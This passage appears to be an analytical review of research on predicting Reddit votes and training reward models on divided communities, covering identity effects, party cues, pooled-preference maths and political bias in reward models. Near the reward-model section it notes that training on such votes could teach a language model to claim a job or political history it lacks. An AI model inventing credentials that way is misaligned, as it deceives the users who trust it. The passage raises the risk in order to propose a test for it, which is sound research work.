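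People who make the claim about political forums usually assume that members of specialist forums want the same thing. Some specialist forums have clear standards. r/askscience forbids jokes and discourages personal anecdotes, and r/AskHistorians expects evidence. The rules are public, and moderators remove many of the comments that break them. If voters use the same criteria, they should vote the same way whatever their politics.

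However, rules are better evidence of what moderators want than of what voters want. In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about nine values, including the quality of content, trust, safety and members' say in moderators' decisions. Moderators ranked safety and engagement higher than other members of the same forums did, and were less keen on giving members a say.

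Ordinary members also disagreed with each other. For each value, Weld and colleagues measured how far a person's ranking was from the average in their subreddit, in subreddits with at least 15 responses. The average distance was 1.97 places for safety and 1.74 for the other values. If people had ranked the nine values at random, it would have been about 2.2, so members of the same forum agreed only a little more than they would by chance. They also disagreed more about how safe their forum was than about the current state of the other values, with average distances of 2.67 and 1.81 points on an 11-point scale.

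This is good evidence that disagreement is common well beyond politics, but it can't show whether specialist forums have less of it. Weld and colleagues had no separate category for politics, and they grouped r/science with r/worldnews under news. People who rank values differently may still vote alike. For example, someone who cares most about trust and someone who cares most about quality could both upvote a clear answer with good sources.

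Voters in different forums seem to like many of the same qualities. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) examined the values expressed in highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits. In the 2016 data, all 80 rewarded humorous and concise comments, and 77 rewarded relatable ones. In the 2022 data, r/legaladvice was the only forum that did not reward humour, presumably because its members want practical answers to legal questions. A model that knows which forum a comment comes from can use such differences. But the study examined popular comments, so it shows what many voters liked but not how many others disagreed.

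Experts can also disagree about the substance of an answer. Suppose two well-sourced comments in r/AskHistorians explain the fall of a city, one by drought and the other by invasion. If historians are divided, the winner may depend on who reads the thread, just as in a political forum. The winner may even be harder to predict than in a political forum, where the same camps oppose each other in thousands of threads and a model can learn which one usually wins, because the dispute about drought may never come up again.

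Disputes between experts probably do limited damage, because most readers of a specialist forum are unlikely to have a position on them and can vote on what they can see, such as length, clarity and sources. A model can learn those preferences, though these voters may reward an answer that merely looks expert. Expert disputes also tend to concern one question at a time, whereas party loyalty can influence votes on almost any political subject.

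Low accuracy in a specialist forum doesn't have to mean that its members disagree, because even a shared standard can be hard for a model to apply. Goyal and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, ten from each forum. One recurring type occurred in expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, where the model overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or lacked nuance. Voters who know the subject could agree completely about such a comment, but a model without that knowledge would still get the prediction wrong.

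Strict standards for how comments are written don't guarantee accurate predictions either. Park and colleagues note that r/libertarian has guidelines that encourage detailed explanations and references to policies, and in their model, formal comments do well there. Yet it was the hardest of their thirteen forums to predict, perhaps because members who share standards for arguing can still disagree about the conclusion.

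Political camps sometimes appear in specialist forums too. Rajadesingan and colleagues estimated that 49% of all political talk on Reddit takes place in subreddits where less than a quarter of comments are political. They cite r/China_Flu and r/Coronavirus as two forums on one subject that formed along partisan lines. The effect on accuracy should be tiny for most non-political forums. The study's figures imply that about 9% of comments outside the political subreddits are political, so fewer than one random pair of comments in 200 would contain two opposed political comments. The proportion could be much higher within a single thread about vaccines or climate policy.

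## Who writes and who votes

Park and colleagues also blame "participant identity" for the low accuracy in political forums. This could mean the identity of the people who write comments or of the people who vote on them. Readers can see the author's username and may know the author's reputation or politics. Some forums also display a flair, a short tag beside the name that might give a party in a political forum or a field of expertise in a specialist one. The models can take the author's name as input but have no data about individual voters, so the name is easier to study.

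### Adding the author's name

When Park and colleagues added the author as an input to their most accurate model, mean accuracy over the thirteen forums fell from 73.9% to 73.5%. Accuracy rose in two forums, stayed the same in four and fell in seven. The table shows eight of the thirteen forums, with the size of each forum's data and the number of training passes over it.

| Forum | Comments | Training passes | Without author | With author | Change |
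|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/libertarian | 3.66 million | 2 | 67.3 | 69.8 | +2.5 |
| r/askmen | 4.56 million | 2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | −0.1 |
| r/askwomen | 2.13 million | 2 | 80.8 | 80.0 | −0.8 |
| r/wallstreetbets | 49.3 million | 2 | 70.3 | 69.1 | −1.2 |
| r/democrats | 534,000 | 5 | 75.7 | 70.4 | −5.3 |
| r/republican | 502,000 | 5 | 70.9 | 70.8 | −0.1 |
| r/askscience | 426,000 | 5 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 0.0 |
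| r/asksciencediscussion | 141,000 | 5 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 0.0 |

Park and colleagues explain the gain in r/libertarian by "strong individual influencer effects", meaning that a few well-known members attract votes whatever they write. They didn't measure anyone's influence. If scores and predictions are roughly normal on the log scale, a rise from 67.3% to 69.8% means that the username explained about another 7% of the variation in scores. That is possible in a forum with some very active and popular members, but it is a lot for a username to add.

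The fall in r/democrats may be a case of overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of the training data. Suppose that authors' long-run average log scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each author's own comments vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. After n comments, the best estimate of how far an author differs from the forum's average is the observed difference multiplied by

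w = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.5²/n)

This weight is 11% after three comments, 50% after 25 and 89% after 200. If someone's first three comments typically scored twice the forum's average, we should expect the next to score only about 8% above that average. A model that predicts double will often rank that author's comments too high.

Overfitting should be worst where a model passes many times over a small amount of data. That was the case for r/democrats but not r/libertarian. However, r/republican and the science forums had even less data, also with five passes, and their accuracy hardly changed. Chance differences between training runs are the other possible cause, but in the eleven forums other than r/libertarian and r/democrats, the changes ranged only from −1.2 to +0.4 points, which seems too little variation to explain either large change. Still, if something in training could lower accuracy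 in r/democrats by five points, it could also have produced the smaller gain in r/libertarian. Training each version several times from different random starting points would help to settle this.

A further check would compare the gain for frequent and occasional authors. If well-known members are responsible for the gain in r/libertarian, it should come almost entirely from pairs that include one of them. Even that result wouldn't show that readers respond to the name, because a popular member may write better comments or post earlier in the thread, and the name would predict high scores in either case.

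### Votes with the name hidden

An experiment can separate the effect of a commenter's name on voters from the quality of their comments. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identity effects in social media*, using a social news site similar to Reddit. For each viewer, they hid the commenter's username on a random 5% of comments. Over 89 weeks, 6,415 viewers saw 346,559 comments by 3,725 people, with about 11.9 million views showing the username and 632,000 hiding it.

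Showing the commenter's name raised the chance of an upvote by 0.196 percentage points per view, or about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.374. It had no significant effect on downvotes. The average effect was small, but the differences between commenters were larger, with some gaining from being recognised and others losing. Taylor and colleagues looked separately at the 149 most active commenters and found a significant effect on upvotes for 28 of them, when chance alone would produce about seven.

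They then asked which commenters gained. Leaving out the terms for individual viewers and commenters, their model was

chance of a vote = βX + δD + γDX

where X is the commenter's average score over the previous three days, and D is 1 if the viewer saw the name and 0 otherwise. β is the link between reputation and votes when the name is hidden, and γ is how much that link changes when the name appears. The table gives both in percentage points per view.

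| Vote | β, name hidden | γ, added by the name | γ as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +0.424 | +0.163 | 28% |
| Downvote | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% |

People with good reputations therefore received more upvotes even from viewers who couldn't see their names. Nearly three-quarters of the link between reputation and upvotes remained when the name was hidden, so most of it must come from something other than seeing the name, such as the comment's wording or subject. Some of the remaining link may still come indirectly from the name, since earlier voters had usually seen it and their votes may have influenced later ones. A text-only model could in principle learn much of why popular authors get upvotes. It would miss more of what drives downvotes, because the name accounted for over half of the link between reputation and downvotes.

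According to the abstract, identity accounts for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting linked to a commenter's output, reputation and past exchanges of votes. These percentages divide up particular links, like the two in the table, and the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in upvotes and 4% in downvotes. A press release from MIT Sloan (2022) misreported the result, saying that identity cues explained over half of the variance in people's decisions to vote up or down. One of the percentages, 38%, isn't really a share, because Taylor and colleagues calculated it by adding the sizes of two effects that work in opposite directions. Viewers gave fewer upvotes to people who had commented a lot recently (β = −0.207), and showing the name partly offset this (γ = +0.127).

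Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, re-ran the original code on the original data and reported a range of 15% to 60%. The 15% is for replies, which the original range left out, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. For votes alone, their range is 26% to 60%. The findings on reputation also held up when they used a different statistical model. This was a check of the analysis, and nobody has repeated the experiment on another site.

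*New Working Paper* (Taylor, 2014), which summarises an early version of the work, reports that seeing a commenter's name changed both who voted and what voters thought. Viewers were also more likely to upvote a named commenter who had recently upvoted them. This effect should be weaker on Reddit, where people can't see who voted for them.

These results make it very likely that names influence scores on Reddit to some degree. They don't show that names matter more in politics, because Taylor and colleagues pooled comments on all subjects. A respected historian's name may affect votes in r/AskHistorians as much as a well-known libertarian's does in r/libertarian.

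### The same statement under different party labels

Political forums could still differ from other forums if voters react to an author's party as well as to the author. Survey experiments test this by asking people to judge the same policy or statement with different labels attached. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) summarises research in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial sayings when they were attributed to their own party's politicians than when they were attributed to the other party's.

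Party labels also change opinions about policies, though not reliably. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, re-analysed five experiments from a 2023 book, four of which varied a party's or leader's endorsement. Endorsements generally raised support among the endorsing party's voters and lowered it among the other party's. But in an experiment with four policies, the effect was clear only for a rule requiring a two-thirds majority to pass a budget, and was closer to zero for the other three. In another experiment, people said they liked a food less after hearing that it was a favourite of the other side's president. Coppock suspects that some of them hadn't changed their minds about the food and were using the question to express disapproval of the president. People may likewise downvote a political opponent's harmless remark to express disapproval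 of the opponent.

Hertz (2021) tried to extend an earlier party-cue result to three issues and succeeded with only one. Partisans adjusted their preferred minimum wage in response to party leaders' positions, but not their views on national security spending or an infrastructure bill. Even on the minimum wage, Republicans moved towards the position of Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, by 29 cents for each dollar, and did not respond significantly to their own party's leader. A simple preference for one's own party does not easily explain this.

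Party cues also tend to have less effect when people have more to read. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, compared 70 real news articles about political proposals with versions that had no party cues. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. Comments in political forums usually give some reason for their view, so the author's party probably matters less there than in a one-line survey question.

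A model without party labels can still learn from the arguments. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. They told some partisans that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. This shifted the partisans' attitudes, often by more than the message did, but the message remained just as persuasive. If Reddit voters behave similarly, a party label missing from the model's data raises or lowers a comment's approval without changing which arguments voters find convincing.

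In the experiment that most closely matches online comments, labelling the speaker's politics barely changed how much people agreed with a statement. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, wrote 68 political statements in the style of opinionated people online or in person. A representative sample of 508 American adults each judged 30 of them. Half of the design showed the statements alone, and the other half introduced them with words such as "A Democrat says". A pilot with 296 people gave similar results.

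However, the label always matched the statement's ideology (nobody saw a conservative statement attributed to a Democrat), so it mostly confirmed what readers could already guess. In a follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics* (2025) notes that statements from a reader's own side and from the other side hardly overlapped in ideology, which makes an effect of group loyalty hard to isolate. The experiment suggests that naming the author's party adds little when a comment's side is already clear. It therefore doesn't contradict experiments that attach different labels to the same words.

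### Political side in the wording

Sabin-Miller and colleagues also asked people to rate each statement on a 100-point scale from liberal to conservative. Individuals disagreed by about 20 points, but liberals and conservatives gave nearly the same average ratings. If people can recognise a statement's side without a label, a model trained on thousands of political comments should be able to too.

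A model could infer a commenter's camp from an explicit position, such as support for a border wall, or from slang and stock phrases that mostly one side uses. Suppose one phrase is four times as common in camp A's comments as in camp B's, and another is three times as common. If the camps write equally many comments and the phrases occur independently within each camp, the odds that a comment with both phrases comes from camp A are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

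How much the author's side helps predict a comment's score depends on who votes. In the two-camp example, where people upvote their own side 90% of the time and the other side 10%, if nine in ten voters belong to camp A, a pro-A comment gets 82% upvotes and a pro-B comment gets 18%. The model should then predict about 77% upvotes for a comment with the two pro-A phrases and 23% for one with two equally informative pro-B phrases. If the voters are evenly split, it should predict 50% for both, because the wording still reveals the author's side but the side no longer affects the expected score.

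Dissenters are harder to recognise in a forum where they are rare. If 3% of comments come from camp B, a comment with two pro-B phrases still has only a 27% probability of coming from that camp. Most comments with those phrases come from the much larger camp A, whose members use them by chance, in quotations or as jokes. A model needs stronger evidence, such as a stated position, to predict the downvotes that a camp B comment will get.

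Tone seems to be a weaker clue to party than these phrases. Park and colleagues compared how the same people wrote in different forums, scoring each trait from 0 to 1. People who posted in both r/askscience and its parody, r/shittyaskscience, scored 0.33 higher on humour and 0.28 lower on politeness in the parody. For people who posted in both r/republican and r/democrats, the scores differed by less than 0.04 on every trait. The two party forums also reward a similar tone. A model given only scores for politeness, humour and formality would therefore have trouble identifying which party a comment supports, though a model given the full text might not.

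Identity of this kind should make one-sided political forums easier to predict, which is the opposite of what Park and colleagues propose. Researchers could test this by replacing partisan phrases in comments with neutral ones, while keeping the argument the same, and measuring how far prediction accuracy falls. It should fall further in one-sided forums than in evenly divided ones.

### When to give a model the author's name

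A site that wants to predict comments' scores should take the author's name into account, because readers upvote people they like. The name is most useful for regular members with hundreds of past comments and useless for someone with none. Average performance over all test comments can therefore overstate how well a model will do for newcomers, especially if most of the test authors also appear in the training data.

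Using names also creates a privacy risk. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* warns that using real names online now leads to huge, permanent collections of information about a person. Most Reddit usernames aren't real names, but they still link a person's comments about politics to their comments about health or money. A model trained on usernames may retain a judgment of that person after they delete their comments.

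If a model is meant to judge the comment itself, giving it the commenter's name can make its judgments worse. It would rank a popular member's careless remark above a newcomer's better one because voters have done so in the past. If a site then used the ranking to decide what people see, the popular member would get more readers and votes, which would strengthen the pattern in the next round of training data.

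Language models used as judges can make a more extreme version of this mistake. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025) with four AI systems. In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share their government's position. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) sets out a fuller test, in which simulated voters judge posts by three Spanish party leaders, shown with the real author's name, no name or another leader's name. The same test would show whether a preference model's ratings depend on the speaker.

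An author's name still influences the votes when it is left out of the model's input. If voters favour a member who always signs off with "Stay free, folks", a text-only model may learn that the sign-off earns approval. Votes from people who couldn't see the name would be better training data. Taylor and colleagues tested a related idea by simulating a ranking of comments based on their authors' past votes. Votes cast with and without names visible worked about equally well for finding comments that readers would upvote, but votes cast without them worked better for avoiding comments that readers would downvote. But only the site can collect such votes, and Reddit's public data don't include any.

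### Reward models and machine-written answers

A reward model usually compares answers that a language model has just written, so neither has an author with a posting history. Suppose that researchers train a preference model with separate terms for the text, t, and the author, g:

P(a preferred to b) = σ([t(a) + g(author of a)] − [t(b) + g(author of b)])

When the same language model wrote both answers, the author term g is the same for each and cancels out, leaving σ(t(a) − t(b)). The term can still be useful during training because it lets the model account for a famous member's extra votes without attributing them to the text. Researchers can drop it afterwards.

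This correction can go too far because good writers tend to write good comments, so the model may attribute approval to the name when it was due to the writing. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, most of the link between reputation and upvotes remained when the name was hidden. A reward model that attributed the whole link to the name would therefore undervalue what those commenters did well. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the author out of the model they used to score comments rewritten by Llama 3. The rewritten comments had no posting history of their own.

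Removing the author's name also leaves in place any identity the author states in the text. A comment that begins "I'm an intensive care nurse" may do well in a medical forum because members trust nurses, and one that begins "As a lifelong Republican" may do well in r/democrats if it goes on to criticise the Republican Party. A reward model trained on those votes could favour both openings, and a language model trained with it could learn to claim a job or a political history it doesn't have. Researchers could check for this by adding a false credential to machine-written answers and measuring how much the reward rises.

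## What a preference model learns from divided voters

Researchers who want a general reward model can pool votes from many forums, as the creators of the Stanford Human Preference dataset did. When the forums disagree, the pooled model has to settle on one order for everyone. Suppose 60% of the training pairs for a question come from a community that always prefers answer A to answer B, and 40% come from one that always prefers B. If d is the model's score for A minus its score for B, the average loss is

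−0.6 × ln σ(d) − 0.4 × ln(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so training moves d towards ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model then ranks A first for both communities. It gets every pair from the first community right and every pair from the second wrong, so its accuracy stays at 60% however many votes it learns from. A model that was also given the community's name could get every pair right.

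The larger group here is the one with more training pairs, not necessarily more people. Kumar and colleagues collected 8,875 training pairs from r/askaliberal and 2,937 from r/Conservative. Suppose a model learned only from these two forums, and they disagreed about a kind of answer equally common in both. About 75% of the relevant pairs would favour the liberal forum's choice, giving that choice a lead of about 1.11 in log-odds.

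A language model trained on pooled votes can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), smaller values of a setting called β let training move the model further from its starting point. If 60% of voters prefer answer A to answer B, training to the optimum multiplies the odds that the model writes A instead of B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). Kumar and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began by writing the two answers equally often would end up writing A 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

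### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always rank first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied models that lack some of the information affecting people's choices, such as who is choosing, which they call hidden context. They proved that pairwise training then ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of being preferred to the others.

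Suppose there are three answers to the immigration question, and two communities rank them as follows.

| Share of training pairs | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Enforcement | Compromise | Legal routes |
| 40% | Compromise | Legal routes | Enforcement |

Enforcement beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.60. The compromise beats enforcement in 40% of comparisons and legal routes in all of them, so its Borda count is 0.70. Legal routes has a count of 0.20. The pooled model therefore ranks the compromise first. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores put the compromise about 0.31 ahead of enforcement, which implies that the compromise would win 58% of their comparisons, when it actually wins 40%.

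Everyone ranks the compromise first or second, so many people would welcome this result. However, it depends on legal routes being in the data, and enforcement would win without them. Ranking answers by Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport what they like. If the first community pretended to like the compromise least, the Borda counts would be 0.60 for enforcement, 0.50 for legal routes and 0.40 for the compromise, and that community would get its first choice. On Reddit, its members could do this by downvoting moderate answers that they don't mind.

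The theorem assumes that the data include every pair of answers equally often. Both answers in a Reddit pair come from the same thread, and researchers filter the pairs further, so a pooled Reddit model will follow the Borda order only roughly.

A regression model instead learns the average value of each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, so regression would favour including it, while pairwise training would teach a model only that most users prefer to leave it out. Reddit scores don't measure strength of feeling this well. A comment can score 1,000 because many people saw it, so a pooled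 regression model may favour the tastes of people in busy forums over those of people who care most.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how pooling affects reward models, using a dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both kinds did so 25.1% of the time. The pooled model was also less accurate at judging helpfulness (68.2%) than a model trained only for that (72.6%).

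### Adding the community's name

As a simple remedy, Kumar and colleagues put the subreddit's name in front of the question. The table shows how much this raised the accuracy of their reward models. The last two columns cover language models that they trained on the same votes with DPO. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit the question came from. The columns give the share of questions on which it picked the answer written with the correct subreddit name over one written with no name, or with the name of a random subreddit from the same topic group.

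| Topic | Gain in reward accuracy, points | Right name beats no name | Right name beats random name |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | +1.1 | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | +0.8 | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Finance | +0.3 | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | +0.1 | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Gender | +1.2 | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The gains in reward accuracy are small. The 0.8-point gain in politics is about 50 more correct pairs out of 6,431, and the 1.1-point gain in history is about eight more out of 714. For pairs like A and B, the name could add 40 points, so we would expect a gain of 0.8 points if only one political pair in fifty were of that kind.

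The real share is probably higher. r/Conservative's 2,937 training pairs may be too few for a model to learn its voters' tastes. The question can also reveal which forum it came from, so the model without names may not be treating all forums alike. Kumar and colleagues checked this second explanation by training a classifier to predict the forum from the post. Adding the name helped their language models slightly more when the classifier was unsure. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. If the classifier's confidence in the right forum fell from 90% to 1%, the chance of winning for the model with names would rise by less than three points.

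The name made more difference to the answers that the language models wrote. In politics, answers written with the right forum name won almost as often against answers written with a random name as against answers written with no name, so nearly all of the advantage came from identifying the particular forum. In finance, much of the advantage probably came from something else. The name had almost no effect in politics until the models learned from comparisons. When Kumar and colleagues trained models only to imitate well-liked answers, the named version won 50.4% of the time.

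GPT-4's verdicts depend on its picture of each forum, which may be a stereotype, and even the later GPT-4o was not much better than guessing in Li and colleagues' tests on real comments. Kumar and colleagues therefore also asked people who resembled each forum's members to judge, such as conservatives for r/Conservative. Across eight forums, these annotators preferred the model given the forum's name in 46.5% of judgments and the model without it in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. In r/Conservative the split was 50.6% to 27.6%. That lead is large but comes from only 29 questions with three annotators each. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models tend to lean liberal, which would explain why the name helped so much there.

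### One shared model or fifteen local ones

A developer could instead train a separate model for each community. Goyal and colleagues compared one global model for all fifteen of their subreddits with a local model for each. The table shows the AUROC of both approaches.

| Type of model | Global | Local, average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
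| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The local models did better with about 4,000 training comments each than the global model did with 60,000. But the advantage was only 0.01 AUROC for ModernBERT, and part of that could come from how Goyal and colleagues calculated the AUROC. If they calculated the global model's figure over all the forums together, it includes comparisons the local models never had to make, such as between a high-scoring comment in r/2007scape and a low-scoring one in r/askscience.

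Logistic regression gained most from local training, probably because it gives each feature of the text a single weight. A global model applies that weight in every forum, even if the feature helps a comment in one and hurts it in another. Goyal and colleagues found several features whose effects varied this way in their local XGBoost models. Polite, agreeable and supportive language raised predictions by 0.121 on average in the advice forums, but lowered them by 0.056 in gaming, 0.048 in science and 0.029 in politics. The mean of these four figures is −0.003, so a model limited to one average effect would give such language almost no weight. Writing in the first person also raised predictions in advice forums and lowered them in science, while asking questions raised them in science and lowered them in advice and politics.

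ModernBERT can avoid some of this cancellation by recognising the forum from a comment's wording. A comment full of terms from an online game probably comes from r/2007scape, so the model can apply that forum's standards even when the forum's name isn't in the input. This should work less well for r/Conservative and r/askaliberal, whose members discuss the same events in much the same vocabulary. Goyal and colleagues included r/socialism but no conservative forum, so their comparison hardly tests the pooling of politically opposed forums, where pooling should do the most harm.

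Li and colleagues' results suggest that more information about tone wouldn't help much in that case. Adding all nineteen of their attributes raised accuracy by 4.1 points in r/humor but only 0.9 points in r/Conservative. The style attributes alone gave the same gain there, as did the value attributes alone. None of the nineteen records which party or policy a comment supports.

### Prompted models

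Goyal and colleagues asked three OpenAI models, which they had not trained on votes, to predict whether comments would be in the top 5% for their subreddit. The best AUROC was 0.62, from GPT-4o when it was given a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to. With plain prompts, the models missed over 80% of the comments that communities had valued. Asking the models to reason step by step or consider a standard list of human values lowered the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points.

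GPT-4o often marked down short or witty comments as low effort, and penalised swearing even where members accept it. In gaming forums, it rated in-jokes as irrelevant. It made errors like those of a pooled model because it applied one general standard for good comments to forums with different tastes. Goyal and colleagues think that safety training may have taught such models to confuse desirable comments with inoffensive ones.

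The 80% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt asked about the top 5%, but half of the test comments were in that group, so a model that took the 5% literally would answer "no" far too often. The prompted models also gave only yes-or-no answers, which lowers their AUROC. Suppose a model answers yes for 20% of high comments and 8% of low ones. Its AUROC from those answers is (0.20 + 0.92)/2 = 0.56. If its underlying judgments follow normal distributions, the same model could reach about 0.65 by giving each comment a graded score. That would equal the global logistic regression but still be well below ModernBERT.

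The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025, so these results don't set a limit on what prompting can achieve now. Goyal and colleagues gave the models at most three example comments from a forum, and a newer model could read hundreds. Better reasoning may not be enough, because even a very capable model needs some evidence of what a particular forum's voters like. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the three, had the lowest AUROC under plain prompting, at 0.53. In Li and colleagues' tests, o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, was right 56.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o.

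### Votes as a measure of shared opinion

Researchers can also compare communities by training a preference model on one forum's votes and testing it on another's. If it predicts those votes well, the two forums probably like similar things. *Enabling Cross-Platform Comparison of Online Communities Using Content and Opinion Similarity* (2024) uses votes to measure how similar opinions are on subreddits and Gab, another social network. It treats similarity of content separately, because left-wing and right-wing forums may discuss the same subjects but react to them in opposite ways.

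*COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) compares how different communities would answer the same political survey questions. The agreement score was 0.01 between r/Liberal and r/Conservative, 0.36 between r/Conservative and r/Anarcho_Capitalism, and 0.59 between r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald. A developer with too few votes from r/Conservative could use such scores to choose which forums to pool with it, and could reasonably include r/AskThe_Donald but not r/Liberal.

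High accuracy in a second forum doesn't guarantee that the two forums share opinions. In the earlier example of a one-sided forum, 6% of pairs contained one comment from each side, and a model that got all of these opposed pairs right reached about 68% accuracy. In a similar forum that leans the other way, the model would get every opposed pair wrong, but its accuracy would fall only to about 62% if it did equally well on the other pairs. Researchers would need to report accuracy on opposed pairs separately to see the disagreement.

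They should also leave out timing. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* trains models on one subreddit and tests them on another. Models that used the text of comments lost more accuracy than models that used only the speed of commenting and the shape of the thread. The latter lost very little between r/AskMen and r/AskWomen. The paper's models predicted controversy rather than approval, but a preference model that relies on timing could probably also transfer well between forums with little in common.

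### Approval and quality

A model that predicted every vote in r/Conservative correctly could still be a poor judge of comments, because it would rank a false claim above its correction whenever the voters did. In one of Kumar and colleagues' test questions, a member of that forum wanted a news source that was right about 90% of the time. The model without the forum's name recommended CNN, the New York Times and the Guardian, among others. The model with the name recommended Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all three annotators expected its answer to be more popular there. The member had asked about accuracy, but both models had learned from votes only what readers liked.

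In political forums, approval depends partly on agreement. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (2020) estimated the political positions of Reddit users and forums from their activity. Users whose contributions scored higher in a forum tended to be closer to its position. This fits the idea that many voters reward their own side, but it doesn't prove that agreement caused the higher scores, since people may also write better where they feel at home.

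The most accurate model can therefore be the most partisan one. In the example of a one-sided forum, a model that ignores political side and judges only how well each comment is argued would get about half of the opposed pairs right, if both sides argue equally well. It would be about three points less accurate than a model that always favours the majority, a larger difference than Kumar and colleagues found between politics and science.

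Li and colleagues warn that upvotes may show what is popular in a community rather than what is desirable, and that better preference models could strengthen echo chambers. Kumar and colleagues add that a model adapted to a community may exclude members whose views differ from the majority's. If a site ranks comments with such a model, it may place dissenting comments low before anyone has voted on them.

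Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, tends to leave out unpopular comments when it combines posts and comments from across the site into one reply. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited the tool by submitting 10,000 questions from twenty advice and support forums, three times each. Within a thread, the comments it selected had a median score percentile of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for those it didn't select. Of the selected comments, 0.53% had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

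The tool also mixes communities. Fewer than a fifth of the posts it retrieved came from the forum where the question originated, and a typical reply drew on about seven forums. It was more likely to select formally written comments and less likely to select those describing personal experience, even after the researchers allowed for each comment's score and position. First-person singular pronouns made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the words in the finished replies.

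The audit can't show that scores caused these choices, because popular comments may also be more relevant, though the main results held up when the researchers checked for this. The audit included no political forums. In a political forum, favouring highly scored comments would probably give readers mostly the majority's answer, with no sign that others had disagreed.

### Political bias in reward models

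Reward models can also have a political slant even when nobody chose a partisan forum as training data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested several open reward models and found that all of them gave higher rewards to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. Models trained only to tell true statements from false ones usually leaned left as well, even after the researchers removed explicitly political content from the training data. The lean was usually stronger in larger models, and the researchers could not establish its cause.

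Some of a reward model's political lean may come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives this explanation. If it is right, a reward model trained only on votes from r/AskHistorians could have a political lean that the forum's members never expressed. A developer could check for this by using the model to score paired political statements before and after training it on the votes.

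Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a different pattern. Elle had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from groups with more extreme ideologies. The models also ranked supporters of different parties in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.83.

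These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence of a left-wing lean, because Elle's method depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 2 and 1 for two possible answers convert to 73% and 27%, while scores of 4 and 2 convert to 88% and 12%. But *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. On one measure of bias about occupations, the average size of the score differences was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another. A model with very small differences gives nearly equal percentages to every answer, so it seems closest to whichever group is most divided. The paired statements are better evidence of political direction, because their results depend only on the order of the scores.

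The style of an answer also affects a reward model's score, and could outweigh its politics. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) varied the values and the style of answers separately. The reward models it tested gave higher scores to secular values and self-expression, and to long, formal and difficult writing, but style affected the scores more than values did. A developer can't easily remove such biases by describing the intended audience, since Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer reward models towards a group's preferences. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a forum's name had some effect, but they had trained their models on votes labelled with that name.

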